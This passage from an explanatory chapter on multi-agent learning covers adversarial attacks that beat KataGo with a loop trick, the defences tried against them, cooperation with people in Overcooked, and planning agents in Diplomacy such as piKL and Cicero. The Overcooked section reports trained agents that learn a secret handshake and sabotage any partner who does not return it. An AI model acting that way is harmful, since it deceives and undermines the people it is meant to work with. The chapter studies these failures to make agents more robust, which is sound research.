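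*Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, includes a theory from KataGo's creator, David Wu. He suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails for groups that form a loop. As evidence, he notes that KataGo solves similar problems correctly when there is no large loop.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way, so the weakness is evidently common to many programs. The trained adversary's exact moves, however,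 seem to suit only KataGo. It won just 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had practised on.

### Whether the adversary is irrational

The adversary wins nearly every game against KataGo, although it is a terrible player by ordinary standards and loses to human amateurs. Its weakness against other players does not make it imperfectly rational, because the best action depends on the opponent, and its record against KataGo leaves little room for better moves. It is close to a best response to a single strategy, much like the poker counter-strategies that beat their targets and lost to most other programs. Pelrine was clearly acting rationally, since he deliberately chose such moves because he knew they would work.

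Treating this opponent as irrational could also lead a designer to the wrong safeguard. A quantal response model fitted to ordinary players and using KataGo's own evaluations would give many of the adversary's moves very little probability, because those evaluations wrongly rate them as serious errors. Exploitability is a better guide here because it assumes nothing about how the opponent chooses moves.

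Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A few adversaries would spread quickly among copies of KataGo and die out among amateurs. If these wins were certain, the three types' shares of the population would keep rising and falling in turn under the replicator equation, as with the side-blotched lizards.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

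Wang and colleagues had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. Self-play trains a program against an opponent that is trying to beat it, and some idealised forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games. Earlier researchers had also argued that in games like Go, rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players improve.

The proofs require training to converge to a best response. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes three ways training can fall short of this in practice. Play may cycle, it may settle on a strategy that no small change improves, or the network may be unable to represent the best strategy.

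Self-play also concentrates on positions that the program itself tends to reach. KataGo uses the same network to evaluate each position for both sides. If the network wrongly rates a loop as safe, the opposing side is unlikely to attack it, so few training games show the loop being captured. Millions more games may improve the program's ordinary play without correcting the mistake.

### Training on the attack

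From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, from positions with loops. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47 per cent of games when the network used 4,096 visits.

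Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained adversaries against later networks. They also tried a more thorough defence, training KataGo against the latest adversary, then training a new adversary against the result, and repeating this for nine rounds. About 18 per cent of the defender's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained to beat each network, including the earlier results from Wang and colleagues.

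| Network under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on loops | 47% | – |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on loops | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on loops | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, and some trained for longer than others, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent does not mean that the defence got worse. The defended networks were harder to beat than the 2022 one, but an opponent that amateurs can defeat should not win close to half its games against them.

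After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries most of the time when it used at least 16 visits. The final adversary needed only about a quarter of the defender's training compute. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using under 5 per cent of the defender's compute. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence offered some protection. The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play, and the undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of ordinary games against it.

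Nearly all the successful attacks were new versions of the loop, with a different shape or a different arrangement of stones inside. People hardly notice these differences, and they defend against every version in the same way. One attack on the December 2023 network was of a different kind. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where it needed to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented the recapture. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

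### Changing the network

The programs that lost to the loop all used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. A loop can stretch across much of the board, so this design was an obvious possible cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it played at roughly the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary retrained against it won 78 per cent of games. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits.

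Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely cause. A 2025 experiment by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates this conclusion. They trained a convolutional network and a mixed network, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players. Neither network learned 19-by-19 Go from self-play. The networks then played the original adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a loop. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70 per cent of games and against the mixed one in 24 per cent.

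The convolutional network's failure suggests that a network can have this weakness without training by self-play. Strong human players presumably build few such loops against each other, so a network trained on their games would have little chance to learn about them either. The mixed network's success is encouraging but limited, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and KataGo's May 2023 network had also looked safe against the old adversary.

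### Training against a population

The rock-paper-scissors agent PopRL did well partly because it had trained against many styles of play. Czempin and Gleave used two small zero-sum games to test whether training against varied opponents also protects an agent from adversaries trained after it. They trained a main agent against several opponents that kept learning and differed only in their random starting points. Researchers use varied partners in cooperative games for similar reasons.

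In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to adversaries trained for fewer than 15 million on average. Training agents against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally raised the number of steps an adversary needed to beat them, and 80 opponents almost doubled it. The results were noisy, and training with 80 opponents took 81 times as much computing as self-play. Adversaries that continued training eventually beat the population-trained agents too. Against self-play agents, longer training worsened the adversaries' average results, perhaps because the training was unstable.

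In Simple Push, each player wants to be closer to a target than the other, but only one of them knows which of two landmarks is the target. Czempin and Gleave managed to train a successful adversary only after they let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the score. A perfect player would ignore these messages, but they gave an adversary another way to confuse an imperfect one. Training against two opponents made the uninformed player significantly more robust than self-play did, and training against more, up to 16, brought no clear further gain.

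Robustness therefore increased with population size in only one of the two games. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, which a small number of opponents can cover, while Laser Tag allows more variation. Go allows far more variation than either. Tseng and colleagues propose population methods as a possible next step for Go, but in their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so a large population of good attackers would take a lot of computing to produce.

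### Go programs in 2026

The win rates above are for programs from 2022 to 2024, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has since moved to transformer networks. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these networks analyze games better and misread complicated fights less often. No one appears to have published a test with a new adversary trained against them, so their robustness is unknown. They may handle loops better, as Ju and colleagues' mixed network did, but greater strength did not protect earlier versions.

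The programs' ordinary strength is better documented. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap, which Son values at about 18 points in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Before the match, Shin said that people cannot beat AI in an even game, and he planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He told Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* that in 2016 clever moves could lure programs into mistakes, but that a player now has to match them in skill. His win is little evidence of how KataGo would do against an opponent trained to find its blind spots.

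KataGo's second move in the first game was unusual, and Shin judged it to be about a one-point mistake. But it made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost the game. After the series he told The Korea Times that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. This fits the way its search works, which assumes that the opponent will reply as KataGo would. Under that assumption, there is little to gain from a trap that would fool a person but not another copy of KataGo.

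## Overcooked: cooperating with partners who make mistakes

A Go program usually benefits when its opponent makes a mistake, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a move that guarantees it a payoff of at least 3, and it gets 7 if the opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that gives both players 8 if the partner replies well, but only 1, the worst result in the game, if the partner errs.

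### Self-play agents with human partners

To study this problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. Each of the five kitchens is difficult in a different way. In Cramped Room, the players easily get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on which way to walk around a central counter. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them, and neither can make a soup alone.

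Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained two models to imitate human play, each on a separate half of the recordings. One model was the training partner for a reinforcement-learning agent, and the other stood in for a person in tests. For comparison, they also trained agents by self-play and in populations of three that learned together.

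The self-play and population agents scored very well with partners of their own type and much worse with the stand-in. The stand-in's lack of skill only partly explains the drop, because an agent trained with the stand-in scored far higher with it. The agent trained with the other human model came closer to that score.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, explain why self-play produces such rigid partners. In a cooperative game, once two copies have found a routine that works, neither gains by trying another. Training in a zero-sum game keeps producing new situations because each copy gains by finding new ways to beat the other.

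Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. Its lead was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In one kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agent used only one and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it kept walking into people until they gave way.

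Some participants did not try to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. Carroll and colleagues excluded these games, 41 in all. When the games were included, the agent trained with a human model still scored significantly more than the population agents, but its lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The main result therefore applies to partners who want to succeed but play imperfectly, and provides little evidence about partners who don't care about the score.

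### Partners at every stage of skill

Building a model of human play requires recordings of people for each new task. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) avoided the need for recordings by using fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: one before training, one when it earned about half its final score, and one at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as partners. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

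Partners from separate training runs develop different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise, while the early versions give the agent practice with clumsy partners. To see how much the clumsy partners mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the 32 finished versions. The table shows the average number of soups per game with partners that neither agent had played with before.

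| Partner | Trained with all stages of skill | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with weak partners more than doubled the agent's score when it played with the human model, which had intermediate skill. The number of training partners mattered less. Increasing the number of self-play agents in the first stage from four to 32 raised the score with the human model from 8.4 soups to 10.6, and using 128 raised it only to 10.8.

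Strouse and colleagues next had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with agents from every training method. The players were paid ten cents for each soup delivered. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups on average, significantly more than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others, though its lead over the agent trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). That agent may have been at a disadvantage, because its human model was trained on about a third as much recorded play per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had collected.

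Training with partners of varied skill doesn't prepare an agent for every way partners can differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, and a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent added onions to the person's tomato soups, which made them worthless. All its training partners had learned to maximise the score, so none had such a preference.

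*PopGen* (2026) tested partners that do only part of the job, in a version of the game where someone has to start the pot. With a partner that filled pots and started them, fictitious co-play agents served an average of 3 soups per game and self-play agents served 5.5. With a partner that filled pots but never started them, both served none. The self-play agents picked up a dish 22 times per game but never started a pot. Even *PopGen*'s own method averaged 0.7 soups with this partner. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so training with one probably gives little practice with a partner that reliably does one task and never the next.

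### Why adversaries turn to sabotage

A designer could look for such gaps by training an adversary, as researchers did in Go. In a cooperative game, however, the easiest way to lower the agent's score is to ruin the task. The following game adapts an example from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025). Both players receive the payoff shown.

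| | Partner uses top pot | Partner uses bottom pot | Partner blocks the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses top pot | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent uses bottom pot | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's payoff always blocks the way. The agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

Sabotage can also appear when designers only want a varied set of training partners. Some designers reward agents for scoring well with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else, hoping they will develop different ways of cooking. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* that these agents can instead learn a secret handshake, cooperate with anyone who returns it, and sabotage the game with anyone who doesn't.

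Lauffer and colleagues require every adversary to be rational in a weak sense: its strategy must be a best response to at least one strategy that its partner might use. If π is the adversary's strategy and O its goal, such as a low score for the agent, the problem becomes

max over π of O(π), subject to π being a best response to some partner strategy π′.

Blocking is never a best response in this game, so the condition rules it out. Using the bottom pot is allowed, because it is the best response to a partner who does the same. If the agent always uses the top pot, the adversary chooses the bottom one and both get 0. The agent can now improve by using the bottom pot more often. It ends up using each pot half the time, which earns it 0.5 on average with any partner that meets the condition.

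Rational Policy Gradient trains such adversaries. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with another program, called a manipulator, and learns only to score as highly as possible there, never directly to lower the agent's score. The manipulator chooses its play so that whatever the adversary learns from it will work badly with the agent. To do this, it simulates the adversary's next few learning steps and calculates how changing its own play would alter the result. For example, if the agent walks clockwise, the manipulator can walk anticlockwise until the adversary learns to do the same. The manipulators are no longer needed after training.

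In a game as long as Overcooked, the formal condition rules out fewer strategies than it seems to. If a partner blocked the dish dispenser for the whole game, the team could never score, so every strategy, including sabotage, would count as a best response to that partner. In practice, the main deterrent to sabotage is the training, which rewards the adversary for making soup with the manipulator.

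The method also does little to prepare an agent for careless errors. In Safe or Risky, the condition would rule out an opponent who plays Right, so an agent trained this way would choose Risky. In Overcooked, the method tends to produce competent partners with unexpected habits, whereas fictitious co-play also provides clumsy ones.

### Results in Overcooked and Hanabi

Lauffer and colleagues first used the method to attack a self-play agent in Cramped Room. The agent scored 240, the equivalent of 12 soups, with a copy of itself, but 4.6 with the adversary. It was used to partners who moved around it clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

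They then trained pairs of agents to score well with themselves and badly with each other. Agents trained with an earlier method of this kind scored 240 with themselves but about 1 with each other. With CoMeDi, a version designed to prevent sabotage, the scores were 220 and about 2. Both sets of agents scored badly together because they blocked the dish dispenser when they met an unfamiliar partner, though the low scores looked like evidence of different cooking styles. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, so Cramped Room evidently offers few incompatible ways of cooking.

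Agents trained this way also worked well with agents from separate training runs. In Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, they scored almost perfectly with any partner, including agents trained by other methods. Self-play agents often scored close to zero there with other kinds of partners. In the two harder kitchens, the agents trained this way did worse, but still much better than self-play agents did with one another.

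Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Lauffer and colleagues used two-player versions with three or four colours instead of five. Self-play agents trained with more random exploration cooperated significantly better with one another than those trained with less. Lauffer and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the smaller game, or the agents' lack of memory, may have left less room for private conventions. Their setup is therefore a weaker test of the method than full Hanabi would be.

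The protection also depends on how designers use the method. In a game where two players try to collect coins of the same colour without seeing each other, a self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 to 0.16 under one type of rational attack. An agent trained with the version of the method that had done well in Overcooked fell almost as far, from 0.98 to 0.25. An agent trained specifically against partners with whom another agent did better fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. All these tests paired programs with other programs.

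Selection within a population would not necessarily remove rigid agents, which always walk in the same direction whatever their partner does. Suppose two agents score 240 if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they don't, and 60 per cent of a population walks clockwise. Clockwise agents then average 144 and anticlockwise ones 96, so under the replicator equation clockwise agents take over. A flexible agent that can match any partner earns 240 with everyone and at first spreads faster than either. Once the anticlockwise agents have disappeared, though, clockwise agents also earn 240, and selection no longer favours flexibility. The population may therefore keep many agents that would fail with a person who walks the other way.

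Chaudhary and colleagues prevent sabotage differently. They train a generative model on recordings of simulated agents cooperating, then freeze it. The adversary can only choose the agent's partners from those the model produces. It looks for the partner whose score with a copy of itself most exceeds its score with the agent. A partner that cannot cook at all scores nothing in either case, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. In tests with people, this method scored higher than five earlier ones. Its weakness is that the adversary can't find kinds of partners that the model can't produce.

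### What an agent cannot know at first meeting

All these methods prepare an agent for a stranger by guessing what strangers might do. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, asked whether reasonable assumptions about the strangers could be enough without any guessing. They consider a population whose members meet in pairs and play the same game for many rounds, each knowing only their own payoffs. They make two assumptions:

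- Members are consistent. Their regret, measured against the best single action, stays low whatever the partner does.
- Members are compatible. Any two of them do about as well together as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without making the other worse off.

In one example, a team has two surgeons, one experienced and one not. If both work cautiously, each gets a payoff of 7. If the experienced surgeon works fast, wrongly assuming that the other is experienced too, while the other works cautiously, each gets 3. Surgeons with similar training can usually coordinate with each other, but an AI assistant may not know how they do it.

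Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that even both assumptions together are not enough to choose a strategy that reliably cooperates with such a population. The members may recognise each other by an arbitrary code, such as a particular reply to a series of opening moves. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 possible series of five moves. If a newcomer gives the wrong reply, the members can switch to a strategy that is safe for themselves and reveals nothing about what they want, so the newcomer can't tell which actions would help the members.

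This is a worst case, and few human populations use passwords this way. In Overcooked, the agent also knows that its partner probably wants to deliver soup. Under the theorem, an agent may still succeed with people it has just met, but only if it knows or guesses something about their conventions.

The agent can gain that knowledge by watching members of the population play with each other. If it imitates them for the whole interaction, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the code, and a single mistake can do lasting harm if members never forgive it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that the agent can learn from fewer recordings if the members are consistent as well as compatible. It imitates a member only during an opening phase and then commits to a fixed strategy.

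Suppose the partner worked cautiously in eight of every ten opening rounds and at a balanced pace in the other two. The agent picks "cautious" with probability 0.8 and "balanced" with probability 0.2. For the rest of the interaction, it repeats the mix of actions it used in the rounds when the partner made the choice it picked. If the partner made that choice again, it would earn as much on average as it did in those rounds. A consistent partner will find a reply that is about as good or better. Since members are compatible, and the agent has behaved like one of them, the opening payoffs should already have been good.

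The number of recordings needed now grows exponentially only with the length of the opening. The guarantee still depends on the partner adapting, and any loss from adapting badly adds to the possible shortfall. The guarantee is therefore weaker for people who keep repeating the same mistake.

### Tests with people up to 2026

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since it could no longer rely on a routine that suits only one. Jha and colleagues tested this by training an agent only with copies of itself, using a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable kitchens. When playing with people, the agent scored higher than agents trained with populations of partners in a single kitchen, and participants rated it above every other method in the study.

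Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined the two. They trained several self-play agents across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's move. In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than agents trained with five other methods, including fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' method. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while the fictitious co-play and CoMeDi agents had trained separately for each.

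The agent adjusts to its partner's skill. In one situation, it holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion, and a pot slightly further away contains two. With a skilled partner, it usually uses the nearest pot, since the partner is likely to bring the third onion. With a weak partner, it tends to use the further pot, which completes at least one soup. Zhang and colleagues could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state. When the agent played with people, this estimate loosely matched their reported experience with Overcooked.

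Other recent studies also found better results with agents that do more than prepare for varied partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that an agent adjusting to its partner's skill and style scored 22 to 47 per cent more with people than HiPT, an earlier method. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) trained an agent to steer its team towards patterns of play that had earned high scores in training. When tested with 30 people, in teams of two people and one agent, it outscored methods that rely mainly on varied partners.

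These studies can't be combined into a single ranking, because they used different kitchens and competing methods, and in each one the researchers' own method came first. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, also shows that an agent can work well with people despite flaws in its training. Lauffer and colleagues later found that the method encourages sabotage, but in the paper's study of 25 people, the CoMeDi agent scored higher in Coordination Ring than an expert human partner did.

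Most of the simulated partners in this research also make the mistakes of half-trained networks, which may not resemble human mistakes. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, instead give partners human limits. These partners react 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average and miss small changes in speed and angle, but otherwise play as well as they can. The two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Early results suggest that these partners play more like people than unrestricted agents do, and that agents trained with them do as well with unfamiliar programs as the best alternatives. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the trained agents with people and check whether rankings based on play with programs predict the results.

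## Diplomacy: planning that stays close to how people play

In the board game Diplomacy, an agent needs help from other players, as it does in Overcooked, but instead of sharing a score, only one player can win, and an ally may attack on the next turn. Seven players each control a European power on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and can keep one army or fleet per centre. A player wins by holding 18 centres.

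All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks on a defended province usually need support, so players have to cooperate to make progress. In the full game, they negotiate in private before each turn, but nobody has to keep a promise. In the "no-press" version, they can communicate only through their orders.

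If nobody wins, a common scoring system gives each player a score equal to the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average 14.3 per cent each.

### Strong play that fails in other company

Diplomacy players often have to coordinate on one of several equilibria, because an order to support a move has no effect unless it matches that move exactly. Suppose France and Germany can take a province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. France attacking with German support is one equilibrium, and Germany attacking with French support is another. If each supports an attack that the other never makes, they gain nothing, as when the couple in the Battle of the Sexes follow different equilibria.

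In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA considers a small sample for each player, computes an approximate equilibrium among them, and learns from the result.

Researchers first tested this method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA averaged 87 per cent in 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, it was still exploitable, and an adversary trained against it won about 90 per cent of games.

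For the seven-player game, the researchers trained a new DORA agent and ran games in which one copy of an agent played with six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent that plans with networks trained on human games. The "human-start" agent learned by self-play like DORA, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept using one of them to propose candidate orders.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's average score |
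|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA used the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. This is probably because they had learned different equilibria, since lack of skill can't explain it.

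Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that testing one agent among copies of another shows whether it can invade their population. A lone SearchBot scores 1.1 per cent among DORAs, which average 16.5 per cent each, and a lone DORA scores 11.0 per cent among SearchBots, which average 14.8 per cent. Neither could spread from small numbers among the other, so whichever started out common would stay common. The human-start agent would spread among SearchBots but not among DORAs.

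### How piKL chooses a move

An agent could fit in with people by copying them, but networks that only imitate human play are usually weaker than good human players. Jacob and colleagues proposed a compromise called piKL. In Diplomacy, where an action is a full set of orders for one turn, it works as follows:

1. Train a network on human games to estimate τ(a), the probability that a person in a given position would choose action a.
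2. Take up to 30 of the likeliest actions for each player.
3. Estimate Q(a), the expected score from each action given the current predictions of what the other players will do. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions are.
4. Give each action the probability P(a) = τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b)·exp(Q(b)/λ), where the sum runs over all the player's candidate actions b.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all players, averaging the predictions over the rounds.

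The formula in step 4 maximises the expected score minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from τ, which measures how far the agent's choices depart from human ones. If people chose all actions equally often, the formula would be quantal response with a precision of 1/λ, so with a higher λ here, payoffs influence the agent's choices less.

Suppose a player has three possible actions. The usual one is worth slightly less than the other two.

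| Action | Expected score | Chosen by people | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.20 | 70% | 63% | 8% |
| Less common | 0.23 | 25% | 30% | 59% |
| Rare | 0.24 | 5% | 7% | 32% |

At the high λ, the probabilities stay close to human play. At the low λ, the player mostly avoids the usual action but still prefers the less common action, because it is nearly as good as the rare one and five times as popular. At a λ of 0.001, the player would choose the rare action over 99.9 per cent of the time. In general, an action that people choose a tenth as often as another needs an expected score 2.3λ higher to be equally likely, which is 0.23 when λ is 0.1 and 0.023 when λ is 0.01.

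In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with a λ of 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network. With a λ of 0.001, it scored slightly higher than the same kind of search without the human term, and predicted their orders better.

Jacob and colleagues also ran games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents. The piKL agent scored 32.9 per cent on average, a similar agent without the human term scored 31.3, and the imitation network scored 7.9. Most of the strength in this pool therefore came from planning, though the agent without the human term also chose among actions that the imitation network suggested.

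### Opponents from careless to skilled

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally attentive to payoffs. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead draw λ at random for each player in every round of the calculation. A high value represents a careless player who follows habit even when it loses points, and a low value represents a skilled one. Their agent, Diplodocus, normally picks from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 with equal probability.

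In the three-action example, averaging over these values of λ gives the usual action a probability of 18 per cent, the less common one 22 per cent and the rare one 60 per cent. A single λ of 0.005 would also give the rare action about 60 per cent, but the usual one only 0.3 per cent. With a range of values, the agent can assign a high probability to good play by an opponent while still allowing for a habitual mistake.

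Diplodocus itself plays with the lowest λ, 0.0001, so it responds to human habits without being strongly bound by them. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, which makes its openings more varied and more like human ones. It uses the same distribution for every opponent, so it does not identify careless players during a game.

Bakhtin and colleagues also used this calculation during self-play, so the training positions came from agents that played competently but still recognisably like humans. The network learned what a position is worth when such agents continue from it. The team trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

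Both agents played in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. DORA and BRBot also took part. BRBot had learned an approximate best response to the imitation network.

| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
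| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error, and the ranking accounts for the strength of a player's opponents and starting position. A person who averaged 25 per cent over 13 games came second. The results show expert-level play in this group, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

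In games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent, and BRBot scored 18. But five of the eight programs in that pool used the same planning method as Diplodocus, which may have favoured those two versions.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and another called it "exceptional". One expert criticised DORA for repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack, and for making no allowance for players who take revenge when it isn't their best move.

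### Cicero

Cicero, also from Meta, applied piKL to the full game with negotiation (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Its imitation network predicts orders from the conversation as well as the board. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, withdrawal becomes more likely in τ, but the final prediction also depends on whether England would gain by breaking its word. Cicero then plans its own orders, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages to fit the plan. Filters remove many messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.

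Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told that they were playing with an AI. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which may have hidden some of Cicero's weaknesses. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans, and it did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues attributed Cicero's success mainly to better strategy, not better communication.

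### Dependence on human games

piKL needs a good imitation network, and that takes a great deal of data. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an early one, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games. Cicero's designers had about 125,000, including 40,000 with a total of 12.9 million messages. Few other activities have records on this scale. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues noted that methods without human data, such as fictitious co-play, had not proved competitive with people in a large cooperative game.

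The method also inherits the habits of the people in its data. If the imitation network assigns an action zero probability, piKL can't choose it at any λ, however good it is. An action that people rarely choose may not be among the 30 candidates. Self-play loosens this limit, because Diplodocus draws its candidates from a network that keeps learning. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a player named Zijlstra recalls a no-press game in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of his Austrian home centres early. Experienced players would often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in a very strong position.

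Human conventions also help an agent only where the other players follow them. The human-start agent's 3.2 per cent among DORAs suggests that an agent anchored to human play could do just as badly in a population of programs with its own conventions.

### Language models at the board

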